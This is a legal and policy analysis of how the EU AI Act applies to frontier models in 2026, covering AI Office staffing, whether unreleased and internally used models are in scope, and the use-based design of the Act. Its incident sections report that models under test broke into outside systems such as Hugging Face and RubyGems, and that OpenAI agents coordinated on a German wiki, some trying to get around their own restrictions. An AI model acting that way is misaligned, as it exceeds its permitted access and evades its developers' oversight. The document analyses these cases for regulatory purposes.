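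The scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models, how well people can monitor what models do, and AI systems that improve themselves. Five days later, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. According to Constantin's account of the report, both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, and the AI Office sent them formal requests after judging the documents insufficient. Constantin had not independently verified this, but it is consistent with Virkkunen's public statements, which did not name any companies.

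The Commission can request information, evaluate models and order measures before it opens the formal proceedings that may lead to a fine, so a request for information does not mean that proceedings have begun. By early December there was no public sign that it had opened such proceedings, evaluated a model under Article 92, issued an order or fined a model provider.

Four months is too short to show much about how strict the Commission will be. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months after the Digital Services Act's duties for very large platforms began in August 2023, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. It does eventually fine American technology companies, and etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that it fined Google €890 million in July 2026 under another digital law, the Digital Markets Act. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam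 told Help Net Security that he expected orders to outnumber large fines in the AI Act's first year, and that an order to stop using a system until it complied could hurt a company more than a fine.

### Staff and money

Virkkunen told the Parliament in June 2026 that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, according to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. More than 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. A month later, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. The two may have counted differently, but both figures are well below what others had recommended. The chairs of the Code of Practice had wanted 100 people in the safety unit, and a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which Christoph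 cites, recommended at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

The chairs expected 5 to 15 companies to have models with systemic risk, so 36 people is about two to seven per company. These staff must read the safety reports that providers file at each release, follow up on incidents, talk to providers and check replies to formal requests. If the Commission decides to test a model, they would also have to plan the tests or supervise the experts who run them. Other parts of the Office handle copyright and the systems that the Omnibus added to its work. The Omnibus promises the Office "adequate" human, financial and technical resources, but that wording leaves the Commission a lot of discretion over the budget.

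The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, can concentrate on research and testing because it does not enforce any law. The British government announced £100 million for the institute's forerunner in 2023, well before the EU's model rules applied. The institute relies on agreements with developers for access, and it cannot fine a company that refuses or take a dangerous model off the market. The Commission can do both, but it is still building the technical capacity to judge when to use those powers.

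The Commission has begun to expand that capacity. In July, *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* set out plans for more evaluation capacity, meant to be operational by 2027. In September, the Commission was working on its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. This could help the Commission with cyber risks, but less with biological ones.

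Better testing capacity would also give the Commission more legal options. It needs an evaluation before it can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk, so without enough people to run evaluations, it could only request documents, hold informal dialogues or take the much more drastic step of restricting the model.

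## Whether the rules reach a model that has not been released

Most duties under the AI Act begin when someone places a system or model on the EU market. A general-purpose model can do harm well before then, because its developer may give it tools and long tasks before any customer sees it. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before its release. A developer may also use an unreleased model to build the next one, and the Code of Practice lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk.

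In the summer and early autumn of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclosed that models under test had got into other organisations' systems. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that experts disagree over whether the AI Office's powers cover such cases.

Suppose the Californian developer finishes a model above 10^25 FLOP in March, and its engineers use it to write code and run experiments. The developer will release it to customers in September or not at all. It is unclear whether Article 55 applies between March and September, and whether it ever applies if the developer never releases the model.

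### What the text includes and excludes

Under Article 2(1)(a), the provider of an AI system comes under the Act by placing it on the EU market or putting it into service, which includes supplying it for the provider's own use in the EU. For general-purpose models, the article lists only placing on the market.

Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. The text reproduced by ETO AGORA includes an exception: "Testing in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion." The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, which the provider runs outside the laboratory to gather data and check compliance. A test that was meant to stay in a closed environment doesn't fit that definition well, even if the model escapes to someone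 else's server. The best argument for applying the exception anyway is that it protects outsiders, who are just as exposed when a test reaches them by accident.

Article 2(6) exempts systems and models specifically built and deployed "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". It concerns research done with a model, while Article 2(8) concerns research on the model itself. The Act does not define scientific research, but under Recital 25, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, any other AI system used for research remains subject to the Act.

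Pistillo looks for a definition of scientific research in REACH, the EU's chemicals law. REACH defines it as work done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, and classes scaling up a production process separately, as product research. By analogy, training a small model to behave deceptively in order to study deception would be scientific research, but finding better ways to train a company's next product would not. Pistillo admits that the comparison is loose, since the Large Hadron Collider is science on an enormous scale and the GDPR's concept of scientific research includes privately funded work.

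The words "sole purpose" probably matter more than the size of the experiment. If the Californian developer's staff use the model for coding and legal work as well as for experiments, the model has more than one purpose. But Pistillo raises a harder case, in which a company builds a general-purpose model into a system made only for science. Article 2(6) refers to "AI systems or AI models", so the exemption might cover the system but not the model inside it.

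Article 3(63) excludes from the definition of a general-purpose model those "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Recital 97 narrows this exclusion to models used only for such activities. An unreleased model that engineers use for both research and routine office work would therefore fall outside the definition if the article is read literally, but inside it under the recital.

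Most of the dispute is about two other sentences in Recital 97. One treats a provider's own model as placed on the market once the provider has built it into its own system and either supplied that system to others or put it into service. The other lifts the duties if a company uses its own model only for internal work that is not "essential" to any product or service it offers others, and if this use does not affect people's rights.

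The Commission takes the broadest view. It told Soares that providers must assess and reduce an advanced model's systemic risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The Commission's guidelines use the same lifecycle.

### The argument that an unreleased model is outside the Act

The argument for exclusion starts from the difference between systems and models in Article 2:

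1. The Act covers the provider of a general-purpose model only if it places the model on the EU market.
2. Placing on the market means supplying the model for distribution or use there, in the course of business. A company that keeps its model has supplied it to nobody.
3. Before release, Article 3(63) takes a model in research or development out of the definition, and Article 2(8) excludes tests on it.
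4. A model that escapes from a test has reached the outside world by accident, which is not a supply.
5. The provider therefore has no duties under Article 55, including the duty to report what happened.

Constantin reports that lawyers have made a version of this argument about the 2026 incidents, saying that the research exemption puts testing outside the Act's reach. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, is more cautious. He told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" built around concepts such as placing on the market, and that there is no clear consensus on models still in testing. He also mentions the EU's Product Liability Directive, which lets a manufacturer argue that a product left its control against its will. He asks whether a similar excuse should be enough for an AI developer, or whether regulators should look at what the developer did to prevent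 the escape.

The best evidence that the rules exclude unreleased models is that legislators wrote "putting into service" for systems but left it out for models in the same sentence. Pistillo speculates that they saw no need for it, because Recital 97 already treats a model as placed on the market once it is part of a system in service. That is possible, but a company facing a fine could fairly reply that such an important rule belongs in an article rather than a recital.

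Articles 52 and 55 are harder to reconcile with the argument that every duty starts only at release. Article 52 can require a developer to notify the Commission months before a model exists, and Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use.

A defender could answer that these duties bind a developer in advance only because it intends to put its model on the market. That would preserve the exclusion for models a company never means to sell, but not for most frontier models, which companies build to sell. It would also make the developer's duties depend on its intentions. For example, the Californian developer could call its model an internal project in March and announce a product in September.

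### The argument from internal use

Pistillo works for Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models. He sets out the case for exclusion in detail but concludes that the Act covers most internal use. His main argument has these steps:

1. Developers rarely use a bare model. They connect it to tools, files and software, and so turn it into an AI system.
2. Under Article 3(11), supplying a system for the provider's "own use in the Union" counts as putting it into service.
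3. Under Recital 97, the provider has then placed the model inside that system on the market.
4. The exemption for internal processes does not apply if the process is essential to a product or service, or affects people's rights.
5. A developer that uses its model in this way therefore has the duties of a model provider, unless it built the model and system only for scientific research.

In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, an article on the legal site Lawfare, Andrš (2026) argues that companies cannot assume that models they never release fall outside the Act. She connects the question to AI systems that build their own successors, since that work often happens inside the company.

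The Commission's guidelines also give some support. Pistillo points out that their examples of placing a model on the market include a model "used for internal processes". Read with Recital 97, this presumably covers only processes that are essential to a product or that affect people's rights.

The phrase "in the Union" weakens the second step. Most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States, and their engineers may use an internal model only there. Giving staff in a Paris or Dublin office access might be enough for the Act to apply, but Pistillo considers the meaning of the phrase unsettled. He also cites Article 2(1)(c), which covers systems abroad if someone uses their output in the EU, for instance if European staff receive research results from a system in California. Because that provision covers systems, it would not by itself impose the duties for models.

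The third step depends on Recital 97. Pistillo cites Court of Justice rulings that let a recital explain an article but not contradict it, so supporters of his reading must show that Recital 97 explains what "placing on the market" means. They have a reasonable case, because Article 3(10) covers supply "for distribution or use" whether or not anyone pays, and EU guidance on product law interprets commercial activity broadly. But Pistillo acknowledges that his reading would remove most of the difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service, and courts usually assume that legislators chose different terms for a reason.

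People could disagree about what counts as "essential" in the fourth step. A model that drafts minutes for the Californian developer's meetings is not essential to its products, but one that writes the training data for its next chatbot probably is. For a coding agent that produces some of the company's software, the answer might depend on how much it produces and whether people could easily replace it.

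Even if the argument succeeds, it applies only once a company has put a system to work. Pistillo accepts that Article 2(8) excludes research and testing before any deployment, internal or external. A developer's test of a new model before its staff used it would therefore still fall outside the Act, but the same test would probably be covered if staff had already been using the model for a month.

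### The argument from a model already on the market

The Commission's idea of a lifecycle provides a separate route, which works whether or not anyone uses the unreleased version at work:

1. A model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, and everything its provider later builds from that run is the same model.
2. The duties in Article 55 last for the whole lifecycle.
3. If one version is on the EU market, the provider must therefore also manage the risks of versions that it has not released.

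Suppose the Californian developer sells a chatbot in the EU and then trains the underlying model further in its laboratory. During a test, the new version breaks into a hospital's network. On the Commission's view, the developer had already placed this model on the market when it launched the chatbot. Article 2(8) therefore does not exempt the test, because it excludes only testing done before a model is placed on the market.

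This is the stronger of the two routes for the incidents of 2026. It relies less on Recital 97 and does not depend on where the company's engineers work. Its main weakness is that the idea of one continuing model comes from guidelines, which do not bind the courts. A provider could argue that a version with much greater abilities is a new model, even if it came from the same pre-training run.

The route also helps less after a new pre-training run, which starts a new lifecycle with no released version. The Commission told Soares that duties apply from the start of that run, but did not explain how this fits with Article 2(1)(a). If the duties depend on a later release, a developer cannot be certain whether it has them. If they do not, the Commission is claiming authority over models that nobody has placed on the market.

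The Code of Practice may make this less of a problem. Its preamble covers development before a model reaches the market, and signatories promise to continue developing or using a model only if they find its risks acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the safety chapter, so they would find it awkward to argue that it does not cover their test laboratories. But the Code is voluntary, and the Commission can fine a company only for breaking the Act.

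### Applying the arguments to the 2026 incidents

A provider had to report an incident if Article 55 applied to the model at the time and the event was a "serious incident". The reporting duty has existed since August 2025, so it covered the spring and summer of 2026, even though the Commission could not yet impose fines.

The Act's definition of a serious incident mentions only AI systems, though the Commission also applies it to models and to serious security breaches. DLA Piper (2025) notes that many of the terms are vague or undefined, and that industry has complained about this. The Commission has published a reporting template, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

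| Incident | Was the model on the EU market? | Was it a reportable incident? | Did the company report it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | One important model was internal only; the status of the others is unclear | Yes, according to two legal scholars | Yes |
| Anthropic and three organisations, disclosed in July | Depends on the model and the date of the test | Probably, if the Act applied | It informed the Commission; no public confirmation of a formal report |
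| Google and three companies, disclosed in September | Unclear | Probably, if the Act applied | Unclear |
| OpenAI and a German wiki, May to July | Unclear | Doubtful | Probably, but accounts conflict |
| OpenAI and RubyGems, May | Unclear | Disputed | No formal report by 18 September |

#### OpenAI and Hugging Face

During an internal cybersecurity test in July, OpenAI's models left the test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, which Andrš quotes, an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role".

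The exemption in Article 2(6) depends on why the company built and used the model, so the label "research model" does not settle whether it applies. If OpenAI derived the model from the same pre-training run as a product on sale in the EU, the Commission's lifecycle argument covers it. If the model came from a new run, the answer depends on whether OpenAI was already using it internally, and whether it did so in the EU. The phrase "broadest confirmed role" implies that other models took part. If any of them was already on sale in the EU, OpenAI had duties for that model on either reading.

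Bastians and Herbosch conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Lawfare, 2026) that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The duty to report would be least certain for an attack by a single model that came from a new pre-training run and that no one outside a laboratory in California had used.

OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office, and Commission officials quoted by Reuters knew of both the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents before the public did. This does not prove that the law required the company to report, since a company may prefer to inform its regulator when the law is unclear.

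#### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that some of its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency reported that month that the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one internal model, and that the tests went back to April. Article 2(8) does not exempt any model that Anthropic was already selling in the EU on the day of the test. The internal model raises the same questions as OpenAI's.

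The officials who confirmed that Anthropic had informed them expected more information to follow, but did not say whether the company had filed a serious-incident report. The gap between April and July would matter only if, well before it told the Commission, Anthropic knew or had good reason to suspect what its models had done.

Google announced on 18 September that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test. Soares does not identify the version or mention a report to the AI Office. Google has sold Gemini models in the EU for years, but those sales link the tested model to the EU market only if it came from the same pre-training run as a model sold there.

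Unauthorised access to a company's systems will often be serious enough to report, because the Commission treats serious security breaches as reportable. The size of the damage still matters, so a case where a model accessed a system without changing or copying anything would be borderline.

#### The German wiki

Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left each other notes and results on a little-used German wiki for software developers. Four security researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026). They also said some agents had tried to get around their own restrictions and exploit flaws in the site.

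The edits are hard to call serious harm to property, since the site's owner can presumably delete them. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the case does not fit neatly into the Code's categories of security breach or serious harm. OpenAI treated it as misalignment, meaning that its models had behaved in ways it did not intend, and not as a security incident. The company said there was no clear standard for reporting misalignment (Euronews, 2026). The incident may still have been a more useful warning than many reportable accidents, because large numbers of agents cooperated without permission for weeks.

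Sources disagree about whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* and Infobae say that the Commission confirmed receiving a report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*, published on 18 September, says that OpenAI did not report it. The Next Web and Infobae have better evidence, because the Commission's spokesman, Regnier, was answering questions about the wiki when he said that OpenAI had sent an incident report. But he may have meant the earlier report on Hugging Face, or OpenAI may have filed the wiki report only after the researchers had published their findings. Regnier refused to give a date, so it is impossible to tell.

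#### RubyGems

OpenAI's agents also reached RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, in May. Independent researchers disclosed this in September and said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that it could not confirm the claim and that the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to gather public information.

A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report. Soares describes this as a failure to submit a report the Act required, but the spokesperson's reported words don't establish that one was required. Euractiv adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported, and suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty narrowly.

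Whether there was anything to report depends on what the agents did. The site accepted no new users for four days from 12 May, and its operators deleted over 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches*. If OpenAI's agents caused that disruption, the case for a report is fairly strong. If they only downloaded public information, as OpenAI maintains, there was probably nothing to report, whether or not the Act covered the model.

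OpenAI was the first to judge how serious its own incident was, and the public learned of it from outsiders. The duty to report matters more because there may be no American equivalent. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the US would not cover events like the wiki incident. In mid-September, OpenAI published its own framework for reporting misalignment faster, but it can change that framework at any time.

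### What would settle the question

The Commission's fastest option is to revise its guidelines so that providers know what the AI Office expects of them. It could state whether a model that only a company's own staff use is on the market, what "in the Union" means for a company with offices on several continents, and whether a test that reaches an outsider's system still counts as excluded testing. It could also explain when unauthorised access is a serious incident even if nobody can measure the damage.

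New guidelines would not bind the courts, however, and the Commission seems to see little need for new safeguards. A spokesperson said in September that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce safeguards, according to Soares. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, also thinks the legal powers exist, though he wants clearer rules to discourage irresponsible companies. But he describes those powers as allowing the EU to restrict or recall dangerous models "placed on the EU market", which is the condition in dispute.

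Only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. A case could reach it if the Commission fined a provider over an unreleased model and the provider appealed. The Hugging Face attack might not produce a clear ruling, because if a released model also took part, the judges could decide the case without considering the internal model. RubyGems raises the reporting duty more directly, but the Court could again avoid the question of scope if there were a dispute about what the agents did. A ruling would also take years, and companies would keep testing new models in the meantime.

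An amendment would be slower than guidelines but clearer than either alternative. Legislators could add "or putting into service" to the words on general-purpose models in Article 2(1)(a), which would remove the need to rely on Recital 97. They could also extend the exception for real-world testing to any test that affects a third party's systems, planned or not, and rewrite the definition of a serious incident to mention models and unauthorised access. California's SB 53, a state law on advanced AI, shows that explicit wording is possible by requiring large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models.

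Legislators would also have to decide what connection to the EU brings an internal model under the rules. A rule covering every model that companies use in their own offices abroad would be hard to justify and almost impossible to enforce. Legislators could instead limit the rule to companies that already sell a model with systemic risk in the EU, and require them to manage and report the risks of their unreleased models too. This would spare universities and small laboratories, but it would miss a developer that used its first very capable model only internally.

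## Does a law built around uses limit oversight of the most capable models?

The AI Act began as a law about what people use AI for, and the Commission now relies on it to supervise models that can do a very wide range of things. Critics can argue that the Act's origins still weaken this supervision. Their case has four premises:

1. The Act locates risk in the intended use of an AI system.
2. The gravest risks come from what a model can do, whatever use its provider declares.
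3. The chapter on general-purpose models took over the concepts of the law that legislators added it to.
4. Those concepts restrict what regulators can do about the most capable models.

If all four hold, the Act's use-based design limits oversight of the most capable models. Gaps in the model rules are not enough to prove this, because they can have other causes. Legislators may have decided that the Commission should not have a certain power, or the Commission may have too few people to use the powers it has.

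### How far the Act locates risk in use

The four risk tiers fit the first premise well. Gasiola and colleagues point out that the entries in Annex III describe a purpose, what the AI does, who uses it and whom it affects. They also interpret the bottom tier as a decision to accept some risks because the burden of regulating them would outweigh the benefit. Legislators could hardly have made that judgement about a model that people use in thousands of ways.

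Even within the risk tiers, some bans don't depend on what the provider intended the system to do. The ban on manipulative AI covers systems that distort people's behaviour, even if the provider had a different objective. The new ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images can also apply whatever the system's intended purpose.

The Act is only partly built around uses. Article 51 classifies models by their capabilities, and Article 55 imposes obligations on their providers however customers use the models. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, more precisely describes regulation by use as the principle behind the Commission's 2021 proposal. That principle could still limit oversight of the most capable models, depending on how far it shaped the rules that legislators added later.

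### The case for regulating only uses

France, Germany and Italy rejected the second premise in their non-paper of November 2023, claiming that the "inherent risks lie in the application of AI systems" (full text in Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*). They offered little argument for this claim, but there is a strong case for it.

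A model on a server harms nobody until someone connects it to something and acts on its output. The same ability can also be useful or harmful depending on who has it. A model that finds security flaws can help a bank repair its software or help a thief break in. Restricting that ability affects both, while a rule against theft affects only the thief.

Uses are also easier to judge than models. A court can decide whether a CV screener discriminates against women, but in 2023 there was no agreed way to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The non-paper therefore opposed "setting untested norms" for foundation models. *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023) reports the opponents' view that tiers for models would be a "regulation within regulation" and would endanger the Act's risk-based approach.

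Rules about uses may last longer too. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, give an example from EU telecoms law. Some rules applied to telephone companies but not to internet calling services such as Skype, although customers often used both for the same thing. This led to years of complaints about unfair competition until legislators removed the distinction. Meyers and his co-authors see a similar danger in the AI Act's compute thresholds, which assume that developers will keep improving models mainly by training them with more compute.

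They also sketch how a law about uses could have dealt with ChatGPT. The provider of each AI system would have stayed responsible for it, even if another company had made the underlying model. A system with many purposes would have been classified separately for each one. For the manager at the Polish supermarket chain, asking an assistant to rank CVs would have been a high-risk use, but asking it to plan the staff party would not.

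According to Meyers and colleagues, lawmakers had three reasons not to regulate AI only by its use. They expected system providers and model providers to blame each other for any harm. They thought some risks came from models themselves, whatever the purpose. They also worried that a system with many purposes would face fragmented and possibly conflicting rules, even though the Act was meant to provide certainty.

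Amazon and Microsoft, which both sell access to models, supported the project behind this analysis, though the paper states that they bear no responsibility for its contents. The paper recommends that the AI Office reconsider the compute thresholds and that companies share more information about incidents, but it does not call for abolishing the model rules.

### Why some risks belong to the model

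The best reply is that some users don't intend to obey the law. Rules about uses work on the Lyon firm because it wants to sell its screener legally. Someone who wants to make a pathogen will not carry out a conformity assessment, and criminal law already forbids what he plans to do. The developer, though, can make the model refuse, watch for suspicious requests or decide not to release it. Unless the law puts duties on the developer, the law can do little until the harm has happened.

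Some dangers also arise without a harmful use. The models that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 did so during tests, and no customer had asked them to. If "use" included such tests, as a defender of the non-paper could argue, it would cover everything a developer does with a model, including training it, and it would no longer matter whether the law regulated the use or the model.

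There are also practical reasons to involve the developer. Stanford CRFM called it "myopic" to put all the burdens on the companies that build applications, because model providers often have enough bargaining power to dictate contract terms. Bareis added that security gaps and biases in a model can spread into the many products built on it. Correcting such a fault once in the model takes less work than having many firms each look for it.

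Others argue that the usual idea of risk does not suit these models. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) objects that frontier models bring "unknown unknowns", so multiplying the probability of a harm by its impact makes little sense. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) adds that policymakers designed their tools for predictive AI, and that generative AI differs in how developers train it, what it produces and how companies supply it. These arguments give good reason to doubt that legislators can list every dangerous use in advance, but because nobody can test a model for a danger that nobody has thought of, they give less reason to prefer rules about capabilities.

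The non-paper conceded part of this reply. It asked developers to publish model cards covering a model's capabilities and limits, with red-teaming for security as an example of what to include. It also called for protecting foundation models against abuse. Companies could have reported a developer that broke its code of conduct, and the authority would have made suspected violations public. The three governments therefore accepted that developers had to take some measures, and disagreed with the Parliament mostly about whether to make them a legal duty with penalties.

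The second premise still claims too much, because a model's abilities are not the only source of grave risks. Hacker and colleagues distinguish four ways in which AI can cause systemic harm:

- many sectors rely on one model, and its errors spread through all of them;
- several models fail in the same way at once, for instance because their developers used similar data;
- a platform combines a model with recommendation algorithms that spread its harmful output;
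- public bodies or banks build a model into important decisions, such as where to send police patrols.

An ordinary model could do serious damage in any of these ways, depending on where people use it. The non-paper's view is therefore fairly convincing for hiring, credit and policing, where a model's general ability is a poor guide to whether a particular product is fair, but much less so for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The argument needs only the weaker premise that some of the gravest risks come from a model's capabilities, and that premise is sound.

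### What the model chapter took from the use-based law

Kaminski and Selbst (2026), in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, give the third premise its best support. They write that after generative AI appeared, the drafters inserted provisions that "mimicked some of the concepts in the rest of the bill" instead of rewriting it. For example, the documents that model providers must write resemble those for high-risk systems. Kaminski and Selbst also notice an odd leftover in Articles 40 and 41, which let model providers benefit from a presumption of conformity although no model has to go through a conformity assessment.

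Much of the evidence for the opposite view, that Articles 51 to 56 form a separate regime, comes from the same source. Conformity assessment, the Act's central mechanism, does not apply to models. National authorities have little to do with the model rules, because the drafters treated general-purpose models as a transnational matter and gave enforcement to the Commission. The heavier duties depend on a model's capabilities. Meyers and colleagues also call the chapter a "parallel" regime.

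Uuk goes further and sees the chapter as proof that the EU can adapt a law while writing it. He notes that the Future of Life Institute and others had warned about general-purpose AI as early as August 2021, so ChatGPT made a known problem politically urgent. He also praises the code of practice, which experts can update without reopening the law. Uuk works for the institute and helped shape these provisions, so he has reason to view them favourably. Still, the history supports his main point, because the 2021 proposal contained none of the rules on capabilities.

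Whether the chapter is new or borrowed therefore depends on the concept. Four of its concepts limit what the Commission can do, and they have different origins.

The term "placing on the market" comes directly from product law and is the main reason for the dispute over models that a company keeps to itself.

The term **general-purpose** also reflects the Act's focus on uses, though less obviously. The drafters wrote rules for models with no single purpose because the idea of intended purpose did not cover them. A dangerous but specialised model falls outside those rules, and its use may not be on the high-risk list either. Qureshi and colleagues call this a "regulatory blind spot" and trace it to both the Act's definitions and the Commission's guidelines.

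The Act's definition of systemic risk includes impact on the EU market. Hacker and colleagues suggest that this condition might come from the Act's origins in product safety and from its legal basis, the EU's power to regulate the internal market. But they observe that the Digital Services Act has the same legal basis and no such condition. So the drafters could have left it out.

The Act's definition of systemic risk also requires a risk to be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which has nothing to do with uses. This excludes harms that older models cause just as often, however many people those models affect. Hacker and colleagues also warn that if progress levelled off, it would become unclear which models were the "most advanced". The drafters caused this problem by focusing too much on capabilities and too little on where people use a model.

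So the third premise is partly true. The chapter on general-purpose models has its own trigger and its own enforcer, but the point at which its duties begin comes from product law, and it defines the models it covers by their lack of a single purpose.

### What the Commission lacks, and why

The fourth premise is about consequences, and the best way to test it is to ask why the regime lacks certain powers and rules, taking each in turn. The table gives a rough judgement of the cause in each case.

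| What is missing | Use-based design | Political choice | Lack of resources or knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by an authority before release | Partly | Mainly | Partly |
| A fixed limit on acceptable risk | No | Partly | Mainly |
| A clear power to stop a training run | Mainly | Partly | No |
| Clear authority over dangerous specialised models | Mainly | Partly | No |
| An up-to-date compute threshold | No | Mainly | No |
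| A power to inspect a model developer's premises | No | Mainly | No |
| Incident duties for providers of less advanced models | No | Mainly | No |
| Enough people to test models | No | Partly | Mainly |

#### Approval before release

The EU does license some products in advance. Kaminski and Selbst cite the contrast between most product law, where the manufacturer does the assessment, and medicines law, where a public authority assesses a drug before anyone can sell it. They add that a law that relies on recalls accepts some harm before the recall. In their view, this kind of regulation also tends to assume that people will use a technology, and so tries to fix it rather than decide whether to allow it.

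That attitude probably made a licence for AI models less likely. But product law also has a milder option, the notified body, which checks some products before they go on sale. The drafters could have required a similar outside check of the most capable models without leaving the product-safety tradition. The Spanish presidency's plan of October 2023 contained something close to this. The negotiators dropped it after several governments objected, although the use-based design did not prevent them from keeping it.

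Licensing would also require officials who could judge applications. The AI Office has a few dozen people in its safety unit, so it might approve models it had barely examined or delay harmless ones for months.

#### A fixed limit on risk

Levy and Perl observe that no major AI framework has yet defined acceptable risk in measurable terms, so the EU's design cannot be the main cause of that gap. Their comparison with aviation also supports this conclusion. Aircraft are products with a definite use, and their regulators set a maximum failure rate. Regulators can do so because they have long experience of how aircraft fail, whereas nobody has comparable data on how often a language model helps someone build a weapon.

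Letting each company define its own risk tiers was still a political choice. The Code of Practice's drafters could have set common tiers in words, for instance by barring signatories from releasing a model with a named ability unless it had certain safeguards.

#### Power over a training run

The use-based design matters most for control over training. Product law controls what reaches the market, and the Commission's strongest orders likewise restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission might argue that its power to demand risk reduction lets it order a pause in further training, at least for a model already on the market. The Act does not mention such an order, and a provider would probably challenge it in court.

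However, a different design would not have solved the problem by itself. Developers train most leading models outside the EU, where European officials cannot shut them down. The EU's main leverage over these developers is that they want European customers, and a law that mostly regulates the market uses that leverage directly. Legislators could still have made market access depend on how a company trained its model. The Act already does something similar for copyright by requiring developers to have a policy that covers the collection of training data.

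#### The compute threshold and other choices

The Act's design does not prevent an update to the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, since the Commission can change it by delegated act. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and national governments had urged an update, but that the Commission had not committed to one. He expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months. The Commission may have good reasons to wait, since companies also want rules stable enough to plan around.

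In some respects the Act's use-based rules are stronger than its rules for general-purpose models. The AI Office can inspect premises when it supervises a system, but not when it supervises a model. Meyers and colleagues also point out that providers of high-risk systems must monitor their products after release and report serious incidents, while providers of general-purpose models without systemic risk have no comparable duties. These model providers need not even tell the companies that build on their models about an incident. Meyers and colleagues think legislators may have wanted to reduce the burden on these providers. If the chapter on models had included more of the rules in the rest of the Act, the Commission would know more about such models.

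#### Agents

AI agents carry out long tasks with little supervision. Meyers and colleagues argue that agents fit neither the Act's high-risk category nor its chapter on general-purpose models, because they work across changing tasks and much of the risk depends on how people deploy them.

Suppose the Lyon firm sells an office agent that answers email, books travel and can also shortlist job applicants if a manager asks. The tiers classify a system by its intended purpose, and this agent has dozens. The model chapter covers the underlying model, but the danger also depends on whether the customer gives the agent access to its bank account. A law based only on capabilities wouldn't account for that access either. Meyers and colleagues recommend general duties for every company in the chain to cooperate and share information, particularly after release, so that the law relies less on fitting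 each company into a fixed role. This would help with incidents, though it might leave nobody clearly responsible for preventing them.

The fourth premise therefore holds for some gaps but not for most. The design largely explains why the Commission has no clear authority over training runs and specialised models. Political choices and a shortage of staff and knowledge explain most of the other gaps.

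### Did everyday harms crowd out catastrophic ones?

Legislators spent much of their limited time on uses such as facial recognition, exams and job applications. Some critics argue that this left too little time for weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control, and that regulators will now make the same mistake with their budgets.

The early history gives this claim some support, since legislators did not focus on general-purpose models until 2023. But the delay may have a simpler explanation, which is that few politicians believed in catastrophic risks from AI before they saw ChatGPT. If so, a shorter list of uses would not have made them write rules for models any sooner.

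The timetable also counts against the claim. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, while the Omnibus delayed the main high-risk duties until December 2027 and August 2028. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* notes that some of the Act's obligations start as late as 2030. If everyday harms had taken priority, the order would probably have been reversed. This evidence is limited because the high-risk rules depend on standards that were late, while experts could write a code of practice in less than a year. But it does show that work on models did not have to wait for work on uses.

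The Code of Practice also supports this view. It is voluntary, but providers that sign its safety chapter must always assess four dangers for any model with systemic risk, including weapons and loss of control. Unfair hiring and credit decisions are not among the four.

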